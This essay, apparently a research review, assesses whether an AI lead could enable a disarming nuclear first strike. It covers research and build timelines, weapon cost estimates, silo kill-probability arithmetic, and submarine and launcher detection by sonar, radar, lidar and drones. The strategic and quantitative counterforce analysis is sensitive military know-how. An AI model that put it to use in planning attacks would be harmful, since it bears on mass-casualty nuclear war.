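| 3 years | 10× | 30 years | 3 years | year 3.5 | year 4.1 | leader, by 0.6 years |
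| 6 months | 10× | 5 years | 6 months | year 1.0 | year 1.6 | leader, by 0.6 years |

Increasing research speed from ten to a hundred times the old rate saves the leader only about four months, because construction already takes most of the time. At ten times the old rate, the leader needs either a lead of more than 2.4 years or a build time of less than 1.1 years.

The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the rival does nothing until it has its own AI. A rival that saw the threat on the first day could build the counter by old methods within two years, which would be soon enough in every row except the last. But the model also assumes that a counter exists and that the rival knows it needs one. If the leader kept the weapon secret, the rival might start too late.

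The contest would also continue after the first countermeasure. Pimpale argues that an attacker with better AI could work around each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent another. That is plausible while the lead lasts, but once the defender had similar AI, its research would speed up too. *It's Our Move* warns analysts of peacetime arms competition against assuming that either side gets the last move, because that makes the advantage look more definite than it is.

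Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead before it could carry out a disarming strike. He puts the current American lead over China at seven months and says it could easily reverse. If the lead stays at seven months, China would have the one-year countermeasure in the table ready about 1.7 years after the American breakthrough, before even his two-year minimum. His argument therefore holds only if the AI lead grows, the build time shrinks, or the countermeasure is much harder than it looks.

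### How the lead could grow

An intelligence explosion could make a lead of a few months far more valuable. If AI capability doubled every year, a six-month lead would make the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He puts superintelligence in a different class from single technologies such as stealth or hypersonic missiles.

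An intelligence explosion could run on software improvements alone if doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubled the algorithms' quality. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past research don't settle whether the returns are that high, but there is a good chance they are.

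The lead could also last longer than it does now. Pimpale thinks American AI companies stay close in capability largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. A government that guarded those secrets as a national security matter might stop this. But he also expects systems like today's to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, because they need long training. In his earlier essay, he argues that several projects could then advance side by side, with none far ahead.

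An industrial explosion would shorten the build time, which mattered more than research speed in most of the table. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes how one could begin. AI would first direct human workers, for instance by telling them through a headset what to do next. This might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The estimate multiplies three rough gains: a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations and two from moving more people into manual jobs.

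Robots would then replace the workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Forethought estimates that, once AI had automated all cognitive labour, robot factories built with today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate that the economy could double roughly every year if labour were free.

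These are estimates of what would be possible after AI had replaced human labour. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Even if it doubled its stock every year, a leader that started with few robots would have only eight times as many after three years, and it would have to stay ahead for all three. General-purpose factories might also need new equipment before they could make rocket motors or warheads.

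The country with the best AI might not have the fastest industrial growth either. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in expanding industry, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. Pimpale thinks slower AI progress would favour China because of its industrial capacity.

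### Could AI cut weapons costs tenfold?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, estimates that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, without assuming superintelligence or better robots. He argues that aerospace companies spend most of their money on intellectual work, citing the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

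Research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of the two companies' spending. Another 21% to 22% goes on administration and sales, including lawyers, accountants and contract staff. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of producing what they sell, known as the cost of revenues. It covers welding, assembly and launch crews, but also production engineers and purchased parts.

If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the remaining costs would still be 31% to 51% of the original total, so total costs would fall by a factor of about two to three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of revenues would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds at one company and four-fifths at the other. Some research and development spending also goes to propellant, test facilities and hardware rather than thinking.

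Pimpale answers that the price of parts also pays mostly for intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and qualification tests. If other parts are like this, AI could make them cheaper too. He expects larger savings on military equipment, which requires more documentation and staff with security clearances. An AI would need clearance only once, and many copies of it could then run.

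AI could cut the cost tenfold only if computers could do the work that accounts for at least 90% of it, counting every supplier down to the mine. Metals, fuel, electricity, machine tools, test ranges and manual labour could account for at most 10%. Neither the two companies' accounts nor an index Pimpale cites shows that costs divide this way. In the index, aerospace manufacturing is more exposed to AI than about 70% of industries, but exposure measures how much AI's abilities overlap with those an industry uses. It is only weak evidence of how much of the industry's cost AI could remove.

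Mass production weakens the estimate further. Star trackers are expensive partly because manufacturers must recover development costs from few sales. A state that ordered tens of thousands would get a much lower price even without AI, and so would its rival. Materials and assembly would then make up more of the price, so AI could save less. Rocket Lab and Firefly are also young companies still developing new rockets, so they probably spend a larger share on research than a mature weapons factory would.

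A twofold or threefold cut in weapon costs is easier to justify than a tenfold one. It would still be a large advantage, because the leader could buy two or three times as many weapons with the same money. It might also change whether interceptors cost less than the missiles they have to stop. But lower costs do not by themselves shorten the wait for a factory or a test range.

### Why armies may adopt AI slowly

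Governments also have to agree on what to build. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines an AGI with brilliant ideas for drone swarms. Somebody would still have to set up the factories and production processes, and the armed forces would then face thousands more decisions about how to use the drones. People and departments want different things and often keep what they know to themselves. He thinks AGI's most important military effect may be to favour whichever country uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and that a country's ability to do this probably depends more on its society and government than on AGI.

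Fearon compares the limits on collective decisions to the impossibility of travelling faster than light. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But the theorem does not limit how quickly a ministry can choose a drone. A dictator or a wartime government can overrule objections. A government could also save time by letting AI make many of the choices, but this would give the AI more control and create risks for the government itself.

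Military history supports his conclusion better. Britain commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies had overtaken it in carrier warfare. Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much armed forces have to reorganise to use it. In a ChinaTalk interview, *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he said he worried that American companies would lead in AI while old bureaucracies, budget rules and relations with Congress held back the government. China might get the technology later but put it to use faster.

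*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the cases for both fast and slow adoption of AGI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, whereas electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. People who expect fast adoption also argue that AGI could help solve the problems that delay its use. This is a serious objection to arguments from history, because no earlier technology could redesign a procurement process. But an army has to train with a weapon before it can rely on it, which takes much longer than signing up for a chatbot.

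The political scientist Karl Mueller, in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, assumes that large armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also expects a smaller first-mover advantage than people tend to assume. Neither can know how an AGI would change the integration process, but even if it took only two or three years, that would be much longer than the current American lead.

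### Theft, open models and chips

Pimpale's estimate of the current American lead over China is seven months, while The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* puts it at two to three. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes Chinese laboratories as fast followers that are months behind and operate at a fraction of the cost. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* attributes their progress to both Chinese innovation and theft of intellectual property. None of these estimates shows how large the gap would be if one country kept its best systems secret for military use.

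A follower can catch up in several ways. It can learn a rival's methods from employees or spies. This may already be happening, since other companies soon adopted long chains of reasoning after OpenAI's o1 model introduced them in 2024. It can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on, though these can take up several terabytes, which makes them harder to copy unnoticed. Or it can use distillation, training its own model on a better model's answers. Pimpale cites an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, tried this with its Claude models.

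Some developers publish their models' weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that published weights can be copied by anyone and are hard to recall, whereas drones need factories, operators and maintenance. Even so, Ukraine's advantage from cheap drones shrank once Russia used them too. AI models should spread faster than drones, but the weapons designed with those models would not.

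Either country could steal the technology from the other. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States win the race while it took what it could through espionage and concentrated on using the technology better.

A stolen model still needs chips to run on. A country with few chips could run fewer copies, so its military research would speed up less even with the same AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. American export controls restrict China's access to both. Chinese companies have got around some of the controls by flying hard drives abroad and using computers there.

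The United States could also lose access to new chips. Pimpale thinks a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off the supply for several years, because TSMC's factories in Arizona cannot yet replace those in Taiwan. He expects the United States and China to have complete domestic chip supply chains by about 2030, after which neither could slow the other much by cutting off chips.

Russia has no large AI industry or advanced chip factories, and Pimpale expects it to rely on openly published models several years behind the best. The gap may be smaller if Chinese companies keep publishing models that trail by only months, but Russia would still need chips to run many copies. A leader in AI could therefore have years to prepare against Russia, which has the larger arsenal, but only months against China.

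## Whether a first strike could destroy a nuclear arsenal

A state that used its lead in AI to prepare a disarming first strike would have to succeed at several very different tasks on the same day. Pimpale lists six requirements:

1. Keep the rival from launching on warning, by using weapons that arrive too quickly or by disrupting its warning and launch systems.
2. Find and destroy its missile submarines.
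3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy all its silos.
5. Intercept whatever missiles survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance of leaders and publics to use nuclear weapons at all.

A good missile defence would let the attacker miss a few targets, so these requirements are slightly less strict than they look. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept countries from meeting them. He expects AI to make the biggest difference to finding submarines, intercepting missiles and weakening the taboo. Each would take a great deal of new hardware, such as radar satellites, underwater drones, tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors and more precise missiles. His forecast therefore depends on his predicted tenfold fall in costs. A twofold or threefold fall would make much less of this hardware affordable.

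AI would probably help most directly with finding hidden forces. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI would add least to an attack on silos, because their locations are known and American missiles are already accurate. Pimpale also thinks beating launch on warning is the part of the plan that depends least on AI.

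### Surprise and timing

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, the country under attack has to detect the launch, inform its leaders, decide on a response, and get the order to crews, whose missiles then have to clear their silos. A submarine missile fired on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and faster than usual, could cover 2,000 km in about 10 minutes. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes just to absorb the warning and choose a response. The attacker's missiles might therefore arrive before Russia could launch, even without a cyberattack. But a flatter path usually makes a warhead less accurate, which matters a lot against a silo.

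The attacker also cannot count on the defender waiting to be hit before it retaliates. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information about a massive launch, and a Chinese military document describes firing before enemy warheads land. Pimpale suspects that all three major powers would in practice wait for at least one explosion, but an attacker that relied on this could lose its cities if the assumption were wrong.

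Pimpale thinks a surprise strike in peacetime is the most feasible. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, most bombers are on known airfields, and many submarines are in port, so the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. A government has the strongest motive to strike first in a crisis, but the launchers would then drive off and more submarines would sail, making a strike harder to carry out. In peacetime, the government would have to kill large numbers of people without an immediate threat to justify it.

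### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose the rival has $N$ separate targets and the attack destroys each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$\text{average survivors} = N(1-p), \qquad \text{chance of no survivors} = p^N.$$

The table uses 300 targets, slightly fewer than Russia's 324 land-based launchers.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number surviving | Chance that none survive |
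|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | about 1 in 50 trillion |
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

With a 99% success rate against each target, the attacker has only one chance in twenty of destroying them all, even though that rate is excellent for almost any weapon. For a 95% chance that nothing survives, the attacker's failure rate could be no higher than about one target in 5,850. Larger arsenals are even harder to destroy. Against China's 475 intercontinental launchers, a 99.9% success rate gives a 62% chance of no survivors. Many of those launchers may be empty, but an attacker that doesn't know which ones has to hit them all.

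An attacker can improve its odds by aiming several warheads at each target. If one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target and failures are independent, two have a 99% chance and three have a 99.9% chance. An attacker that aimed three warheads at each of 300 targets would then have about a three-in-four chance of destroying them all. This would take 900 warheads, about half of what the United States has deployed.

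Failures are often not independent, though. Thousands of warheads may share one guidance design, and a whole target list may come from one intelligence system. Suppose the attacker normally destroys 99.9% of targets, but there is a 2% chance of a hidden fault that cuts this to 50%. The chance of a perfect strike falls only from 74% to 73%, but the average number of survivors rises from 0.3 to 3.3, because about 150 weapons survive if the fault occurs. Extra warheads with the same fault would help little.

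Shared failures can also make a perfect strike more likely than the table suggests. If there were a 95% chance that every attack worked and a 5% chance that every attack failed, the strike would destroy either the whole arsenal or none of it. The average number of survivors would still be 15. A planner who saw only the average could not tell this strike from one that nearly always leaves about 15 survivors.

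Submarines cause a different problem, because a single missed submarine can carry a large part of the arsenal. A rival might have 295 single-warhead missiles on land and five submarines at sea with 80 warheads each, roughly what an American boat carries. If the attack destroys each land target with a probability of 99.9% and each submarine with a probability of 90%, an average of 0.3 warheads survive on land and 40 at sea. The chance of sinking all five boats is 59%. Better accuracy against silos would barely improve this result.

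### Why silos became vulnerable

Analysts usually estimate a warhead's chance of destroying a silo with the formula

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(LR/CEP)^2}.$$

$LR$ is the lethal radius, the distance within which an explosion would destroy the silo. $CEP$, the circular error probable, is the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. If the two are equal, a warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. The chance rises to 94% if the lethal radius is twice the $CEP$, and to 99.8% if it is three times the $CEP$.

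Accuracy mattered much more than explosive power because a bomb's lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of its power. Halving the error improves the odds of destroying the target as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful.

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their 2017 article, puts the chance that an American submarine warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017. By the formula, and leaving missile failures aside, the ratio of lethal radius to error rose about fivefold, from about 0.37 to about 1.8. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol described one cause in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2017, a new fuze that can detonate a warhead early, above the silo, when it would otherwise fly past and explode too far away.

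The formula leaves out several things. A missile that works 90% of the time cannot have more than a 90% chance of destroying its target, however accurate it is. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of American counterforce weapons, lists reliability, silo hardness, bias and fratricide among the constraints. Fratricide happens when blast or debris from one warhead wrecks another arriving soon after, which limits the value of sending several at one target. Bias is an error that shifts every warhead the same way, so they can all fail together. The United States test-fires its land-based missiles from California into the Pacific, so tests might not reveal small errors in the data for the real route over the Arctic to Russia.

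### Lieber and Press's models and later evidence

In 2006 Lieber and Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia, which they chose as the hardest case. They counted 799 aim points, including silos, garrisons and airfields, and allotted 2,890 warheads to them. Submarine missiles, cruise missiles and bombers would strike first, followed by land-based missiles. To get enough submarines within range, the navy would keep some boats at sea past their return dates while their replacements left on schedule, so that Russia would notice only a few late arrivals.

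In the model, an American first strike destroyed the whole Russian long-range arsenal. Lieber and Press wrote in a companion article in *Foreign Affairs* that the strike would still succeed if American weapons were 20% less accurate than assumed, or only 70% reliable, or if Russian silos were 50% harder. They did not claim that a real attack was certain to work. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) stresses that the same kind of model had shown a disarming strike to be impossible during much of the Cold War. Improved accuracy and smaller arsenals had changed the result.

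Russia was unusually weak in 2006. Its early-warning network had decayed after the Soviet collapse, but Russia has since rebuilt much of it. The United States has also cut its deployed warheads to 1,770, about 1,100 fewer than the 2006 plan used. Better accuracy might reduce the number needed to two per aim point, but that would still take 1,598 warheads and leave 172 for China. The United States could load more warheads from storage, though Russia would probably notice.

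In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) extended the argument to technology in general, which they said was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their weapons. They thought fratricide had become less of a problem because a modern warhead that misses has usually failed completely, so it does not explode near the silo and disturb the next warhead. An attacker could also detect many missile failures soon after launch and assign replacements. They write in their summary that plausible strikes could eliminate even 200 hardened silos. If each warhead has their 90% chance of destroying its silo and failures are independent, two warheads per silo would leave two silos on average, with a 13% chance that none survive. Three per silo would raise that chance to 82% but require 600 warheads. The claim is reasonable for silos alone, if the attacker can spare the warheads and they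 arrive before the victim launches.

War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* simulated the reverse attack, Russian strikes on the 400 American silo missiles, and found it less effective, even though it assumed in Russia's favour that no Russian missile failed and no warhead disturbed another. The smallest attack left about 205 American missiles and the largest about 102. Roughly 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles would also remain. The two models do not contradict each other, because they assume different weapons and silos, but they show that the result depends heavily on whose missiles are attacking.

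The Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang took a view closer to Lieber and Press's. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), he used a simplified exchange model to assess whether China could retaliate after a first strike, and concluded that its ability to do so had been and remained far from assured. Since nobody had attacked China anyway, Wu inferred that it had relied on what he calls first-strike uncertainty, meaning that an enemy could probably destroy the arsenal but could not be sure of doing so.

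China's forces have changed a great deal since then. Pimpale reports Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025, and a Pentagon forecast of 1,000 by 2030. Wu's result is therefore poor evidence about the arsenal an AI-assisted attacker would face in the 2030s, though it is better evidence that an arsenal can deter a first strike even when it would probably not survive one.

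Lieber and Press accept that many countries could make their nuclear forces far more survivable, given enough time and motivation. They expect the widest gap to open between strong nuclear states and weak ones. An AI lead would matter most if it left rivals too little time to protect their forces.

### Can anyone trust an untested plan?

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the probability that a disarming strike would work. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, each depending on sensors, missiles, software or people. It would happen once, against one enemy, and nobody could rehearse it in full. An air traffic system is also complex, but it runs every day and its operators learn from its failures.

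The earlier arithmetic shows that ordinary testing could help little. An attacker relying only on test results would need around 17,500 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was as low as one in 5,850. No state has test-fired a missile type nearly that many times.

Fearon accepts that AI might improve simulations, but says it would be very hard to tell whether their forecasts had become more accurate or were badly misleading. He also cites a stronger claim by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues from computer science that combining data from many sensors to find every hidden weapon may be computationally intractable for any machine, and that the defender can make the task harder by adding decoys. Winter-Levy, who generally agrees with Fearon, isn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

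One reasonable reply is that engineers often do something for the first time after testing only its parts. The Apollo 10 crew flew to within about 15 km of the lunar surface in 1969, and two months later Apollo 11 landed there without a full rehearsal. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design in a nuclear explosion. An attacker could likewise test its missiles and interceptors on its own ranges. It could also track a rival's submarines for years and check its predictions each time a boat returned to port.

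Such tests could justify a lot of confidence in each part of the plan. They would provide less evidence about how the parts would work together during an attack, or about anything the rival had saved for wartime, such as hidden launchers or unused radio frequencies. A first strike would also face an opponent trying to make it fail, which Apollo 11 did not. And the United States could lose many cities if a first strike failed, whereas a failure at Hiroshima would have done it little harm.

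Fearon's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a first strike would be nearly certain to succeed, and weaker if a leader would accept a gamble. A superintelligence might also discover a new way to verify the plan, but the leader would still have to believe it. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. The president might doubt the system, and would have no safe way to check whether it was right before ordering the strike.

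### How much surviving damage deters

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear experts disagree about whether the ability to reliably destroy most, but not all, of an arsenal would be worth anything. Those who follow the theory of mutual assured destruction, the dominant view among academics, think it would not. Even if the United States could destroy 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons and in some sense win, the remaining 10% would devastate it. Russia has 1,796 deployed warheads, so a strike that destroyed 90% of them would leave about 180, and one that destroyed 95% would leave about 90.

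The other school, known as damage limitation, has long shaped American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think an enemy who knows the United States could reduce its own losses will take American threats more seriously. Winter-Levy treats the level of acceptable damage as a political question that technology cannot settle, because it depends on the leader and the stakes.

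A decisive military advantage requires more than limiting the damage from retaliation. Few elected leaders would accept losses near McNamara's threshold to gain territory or influence, though Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments and states already at war might be more willing. Nuclear weapons that survived a first strike would probably be aimed at cities and industry, so even a handful could kill millions unless missile defences stopped them.

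Uncertainty adds to the deterrent. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Wu's account of China fits this view. An attacker with a 74% chance of destroying every weapon might still be deterred by the one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. If it also had to disarm a second rival, with the same, independent odds, its chance of complete success would fall to 55%.

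A leader who expected to be attacked anyway might be tempted to destroy 90% of the enemy's weapons, even though this would not come close to disarming them. Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during an intense crisis or the start of a war.

### Low-yield weapons and the nuclear taboo

Even a completely successful strike could kill many people. Pimpale writes that fallout from a Cold War strike was expected to kill tens of millions in the target country. He thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, and that states are willing to start wars with that many deaths.

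Most local fallout comes from soil that the fireball sucks up, so a small warhead that explodes just above the ground creates much less of it. Lieber and Press say accurate weapons used in this way would produce virtually no fallout. But small warheads must land much closer to their targets. Replacing a 300-kiloton warhead with a 0.3-kiloton one cuts the lethal radius to about a tenth, so the attacker needs ten times the accuracy to have the same chance of destroying the target. Pimpale expects errors to shrink to a few metres, which might be enough.

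Speed is another obstacle. The least powerful American nuclear weapon, with a force of about 300 tons of TNT, is a bomb carried by aircraft, which would take hours to reach silos deep inside Russia or China. The United States would have to put similar warheads on fast and extremely accurate missiles. Conventional weapons would avoid the nuclear taboo, but Lieber and Press argue that the largest American bunker-busting bomb has the force of only three to five tons of TNT and needs a direct hit, which jamming or bad weather could prevent.

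Nobody knows how strong the taboo against using nuclear weapons is. No state has used one in war since 1945, which suggests strong restraint, although fear of retaliation explains part of the record. Surveys suggest that public opposition is weaker than many people assume. In an experiment Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, Americans read about a war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a city would avoid an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% said they would approve of the attack, even when it killed two million Iranian civilians.

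That result weakens Pimpale's reason for expecting low-yield weapons to matter so much, because the size of the death toll did not change many respondents' answers. Leaders might care more about the death toll, or might object to nuclear use at any yield. The survey also described a country that had attacked first and could not destroy American cities in return, so it provides little evidence about whether the public would support an unprovoked attack on Russia.

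### Fallout and climate costs for the attacker

A first strike could also harm the attacker and its allies, even if the target never retaliated. Winds over much of Asia blow from west to east, so fallout from ground bursts in China could reach South Korea and Japan. Small airbursts would reduce this risk, but a plan like Lieber and Press's from 2006, with 2,890 warheads, could spread a great deal of radioactive material unless most exploded well above the ground.

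Smoke might do more harm than fallout. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people after a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan. Researchers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found much smaller climate effects.

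Both studies are about attacks on cities. A strike on silos in desert or steppe would burn far less, although some airfields, ports and command posts are close to large towns. The worst climate risk for the attacker would come from a first strike that partly failed, because the surviving missiles could set the attacker's cities on fire and add to the smoke from the first strike.

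## Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive a first strike only if they stay hidden. An attacker that finds them can sink a submarine with a torpedo and overturn a truck with a nuclear explosion several kilometres away.

Finding a target involves detecting, identifying and tracking it. Detection means noticing a sign that something is there, such as a faint hum in the water or a bright dot on a radar image. Identification means establishing that the hum comes from a missile submarine and not a trawler. Tracking means following the same target until a weapon arrives.

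A searcher can fail to identify targets even with a very accurate detector. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers among 100,000 heavy trucks, and a program recognises 99% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the other trucks for launchers. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary trucks, so ten of every eleven alarms would be false. If better AI mistook only one in 10,000 ordinary trucks for a launcher, only about ten would be flagged. AI could therefore help a great deal, provided the launchers look different from everything else.

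Tracking errors add up. If a system has a 99% chance of following the right truck through each junction or tunnel, it has a 37% chance of still following that truck after 100 of them.

### Listening for submarines

Low-frequency sound is the only signal that travels far through seawater. Passive sonar detects the noise of a submarine's pumps, gears and propeller. Making a submarine 20 decibels quieter cuts the sound power it emits to a hundredth. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions, this cuts the distance at which a hydrophone can detect the submarine to a tenth. If the surface and seabed trap the sound in a layer, the distance falls to a hundredth.

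Early Soviet submarines were loud. In July 1962 an American listening station on Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine across the Atlantic, off Norway. Modern missile submarines are far quieter. The Russian analyst Eugene Miasnikov estimated in 1994 that passive sonar in shallow northern seas could detect a quiet Russian submarine only within a few kilometres. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other.

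AI could help detect submarines by combining faint signals from many hydrophones. In ideal conditions, 100 hydrophones would make up for a 20 dB drop in the submarine's noise. The real gain is smaller because the hydrophones pick up much of the same background noise and sound bends and scatters in the water. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that commercial shipping is also making the oceans noisier while submarines get quieter.

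Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so quiet machinery doesn't protect a submarine from it. But the sound spreads on the way out and again on the way back, so doubling the range takes sixteen times as much power if the sound spreads evenly in all directions. The submarine can also hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so the crew usually has time to turn away. If a state were planning a surprise attack, using loud sonars near a rival's patrol areas would also warn the rival.

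An attacker that can follow each submarine from its base does not have to search the whole ocean. In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* followed a Soviet missile submarine for more than six weeks. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet boats from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, whose research he cites, found that the Soviet navy was sometimes slow to adapt.

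The Soviets eventually adapted. John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow, helped them learn how easily the Americans could follow their submarines. The Soviet navy then built quieter submarines and kept many of its missile submarines close to home, where longer-range missiles could still reach the United States. The American advantage had lasted for years, long enough to launch an attack. But although the US Navy could track many Soviet submarines, there is no public evidence that it could ever have sunk all of them at once.

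### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can carry magnetic sensors that measure the distortion. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Published ranges are around a kilometre at best, including the aircraft's height above the water. Magnetic sensors therefore help to confirm a submarine's position once a search has narrowed it down, but are little use for searching an ocean.

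Pimpale puts more weight on satellites. He cites research showing that, in certain conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that synthetic aperture radar can detect. This kind of radar combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into a detailed image, and it works at night and through cloud. He thinks a large constellation of satellites could monitor the whole world almost continuously.

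The physics of waves makes this unlikely against a deep, slow submarine, at least for the familiar V-shaped wake that ships leave. For a submarine at depth $d$ moving at speed $U$, the strongest waves of this kind shrink on their way to the surface by a factor of about

$$e^{-gd/U^2},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 knots and a depth of 100 metres, about one ten-thousandth of the effect remains. At 5 knots, closer to a patrol speed, the factor is smaller than one in $10^{60}$. The boat also pushes up a low hump of water above itself, but at that speed and depth the hump would be a couple of millimetres high at most, in a sea with waves of a metre or more.

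Internal waves are a more serious possibility. The sea often has warm, light water above cold, dense water, and a submarine moving through the boundary sets off slow waves below the surface. These create weak currents that change the pattern of ripples on the surface, which radar can detect. British and American researchers recorded such wakes in Loch Linnhe, a Scottish sea loch, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but they used surface ships in water with unusually sharp layers. Tides and seabed ridges also make internal waves, so a satellite would have to distinguish a submarine's waves from many natural ones. There is no public record of a satellite reliably finding a slow submarine at patrol depth in the open ocean. Navies would keep such a success secret, so this lack of a record is weaker evidence than the wave formula.

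Pimpale also proposes satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. He writes that lidar at certain frequencies can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Blue-green light travels farther through seawater than other light, but the water still absorbs and scatters it. A pulse that travels down to a depth $d$ and back keeps a fraction $e^{-2Kd}$ of its strength, where $K$ is the rate at which the water weakens the light. In the clearest ocean water, $K$ is about 0.02 per metre, and a pulse that goes down 200 metres and back keeps about 1/3,000 of its strength. At 0.05 per metre, which is common in the open ocean, it keeps about one part in 500 million.

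The green laser on NASA's ICESat-2 satellite, launched in 2018, has measured the seabed in clear water down to nearly 40 metres. An echo from 200 metres would be between 600 and 9 million times fainter than one from 40 metres, depending on which of the two values of $K$ applied. NASA designed ICESat-2 to measure ice, so a laser built to search underwater could do better. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced Project Guanlan, a plan for a satellite that would search to a target depth of 500 metres.

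Clouds would block the laser over roughly 70% of the ocean at any time. A submarine could also go deeper. The US Navy says its missile submarines can operate below about 240 metres. Pimpale's claim about lidar might hold in clear tropical water under a clear sky, but it is much less plausible in the northern seas where Russian submarines patrol. Those are the submarines the US would most need to find in a first strike.

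### Underwater drones and "transparent oceans"

Pimpale accepts that his satellites would reveal submarines only occasionally and says only underwater drones could track them consistently. The number of drones needed depends mainly on how far away each one can detect a submarine. Covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 1,300 drones if each detects submarines within 50 km, about 127,000 if the distance is 5 km, and more than 3 million if it is 1 km. Winter-Levy adds that most of these drones cannot operate for long and can send covert messages only over short distances. Full coverage would also mean placing sensors in contested waters, where the rival could sabotage them.

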